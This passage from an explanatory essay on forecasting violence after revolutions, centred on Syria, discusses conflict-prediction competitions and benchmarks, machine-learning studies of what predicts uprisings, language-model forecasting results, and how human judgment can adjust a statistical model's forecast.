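On this scale, an increase from 9 deaths to 99 is the same size as one from 99 to 999, about 2.3. Adding one to the death count lets the scale include months with no deaths.

An obvious benchmark is to predict no change from one month to the next. This is hard to beat because most places have no deaths in either month. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War* concludes that models could nonetheless learn to forecast changes better than a baseline, so there is some usable signal over a period of months. Models that captured how conflicts recur and cluster geographically did particularly well, even with few other predictors. PRIO still expects a limit on accuracy, so the forecasters and Cederman and Weidmann disagree less than their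 general statements suggest.

Entrants in a second competition gave probabilities across the range of possible death tolls for the year from July 2024. One benchmark was a base rate from a single country's recent past, with each of the last twelve monthly totals treated as equally likely. A model that cannot beat this benchmark adds no information beyond the list of those totals.

Both benchmarks fail when violence breaks out suddenly. In Syria, a forecast that March 2025 would resemble February would have missed the killings on the coast. ViEWS's main forecasts cover fighting that involves a government, not massacres of civilians, so even a perfect forecast of battle deaths would have left out most of the victims.

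A 2026 study in *Cross-Cultural Research* confirms how much recent conflict matters. According to HSE University's *A Study on the Factors of Revolutionary Destabilization*, Ivan Chernomorchenko, Ilya Medvedev and Andrey Korotayev used machine learning to rank possible causes of armed and unarmed uprisings in Africa, the Middle East and Asia from 1950 to 2022. Their program combines many decision trees, so it can detect thresholds and interactions that ordinary regression tends to miss. Armed conflict in the previous year was by far the strongest predictor of an armed uprising in all three regions, and its importance score was at least three times that of population size. For unarmed uprisings, no single predictor dominated in all three regions.

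Conflict elsewhere in the region did not significantly predict armed uprisings in one study, although fighting in four or more bordering states was one of the Task Force's strongest predictors. The two studies measured nearby conflict differently. The Task Force also excluded countries with ongoing instability, so it could make less use of a country's own recent fighting as a predictor.

Recent conflict is a prominent predictor in the study, but this only partly helps an analyst of Syria. It distinguishes Syria from Mongolia in 1990, but not from Libya or Yemen. The study also examines how uprisings begin, not what follows when they succeed. Its main results are rankings of predictors, which do not show how much more accurate its forecasts would be than a simple benchmark.

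ViEWS's archive could provide a better test for the aftermath of revolutions. Its African forecasts go back to 2018, so researchers could score only those made as rulers fell, beginning with Bashir in 2019. That would leave far fewer than 30 cases, and the three-year horizon of the 2019 forecasts would have ended before Sudan's war began.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can process the text of reports that event datasets reduce to counts, and they can give a probability for any written question. Testing them on past revolutions is hard because recent training text includes the outcomes. Even if a model's training data is older, its search tool may return a later article that reveals the outcome. The most reliable tests therefore use events that have not happened yet.

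ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, works this way. Its questions cover many subjects, including levels of violence and protest in particular countries, measured with ACLED's data. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of about 0.10 after adjusting for difficulty. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, did better, at about 0.08. Language models had already overtaken the general public, and the institute projected from the trend that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Models have become much more capable since, so the 2025 scores are not a reliable guide to the current gap.

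Systems that let a language model search for news and then combine several forecasts had also begun to compete with human forecasters. One from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants in Metaculus's summer 2025 cup.

Like the human tournaments, these tests use mixed sets of questions that mostly close within weeks or months, so they do not measure how well a language model would estimate the risk of civil war over five years. A model trained on far more text about Libya than about Paraguay might also be biased toward disasters, as human memory tends to be. Researchers could check for this by asking the model about the same country with and without mentioning Libya and comparing the probabilities.

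### Adding judgment to a model

The US government's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether people and models do better together. One entrant, SAGE, showed its users forecasts from statistical models and then combined the users' answers with the models' forecasts. Over eight months, 1,085 people worked on 398 questions. The combined system was more accurate than a comparison group that had no machine forecasts, and skilled forecasters did better when they saw a model's forecast than when they saw only the historical data.

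A language model can also help people forecast better, though not necessarily by giving good advice. In an experiment with 991 people, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave some of them an assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice and others one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than people given a weaker model that offered no forecasts, so discussing the question may have mattered as much as the assistant's answer.

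None of these experiments focused on violence after revolutions, but there is good reason to expect judgment to be useful there, because people can consider important facts that are too unusual for a statistical model to include. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. A Kurdish-led army's agreement to merge with Syria's is the same kind of fact.

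Such facts are rarely as decisive as a broken leg, so it is safer to adjust the model's forecast than to discard it. Suppose a model puts the risk of civil war in Syria at 25 percent over five years, and an analyst thinks an agreement like the Kurdish one is half as likely in countries heading for war as in those that will stay at peace. The odds of war fall from 1:3 to 1:6, and the risk to about 14 percent. But if the model uses event data and the agreement has already reduced clashes in the northeast, the 25 percent partly reflects the agreement. The adjustment should then be smaller, so the analyst needs to know what went into the model.
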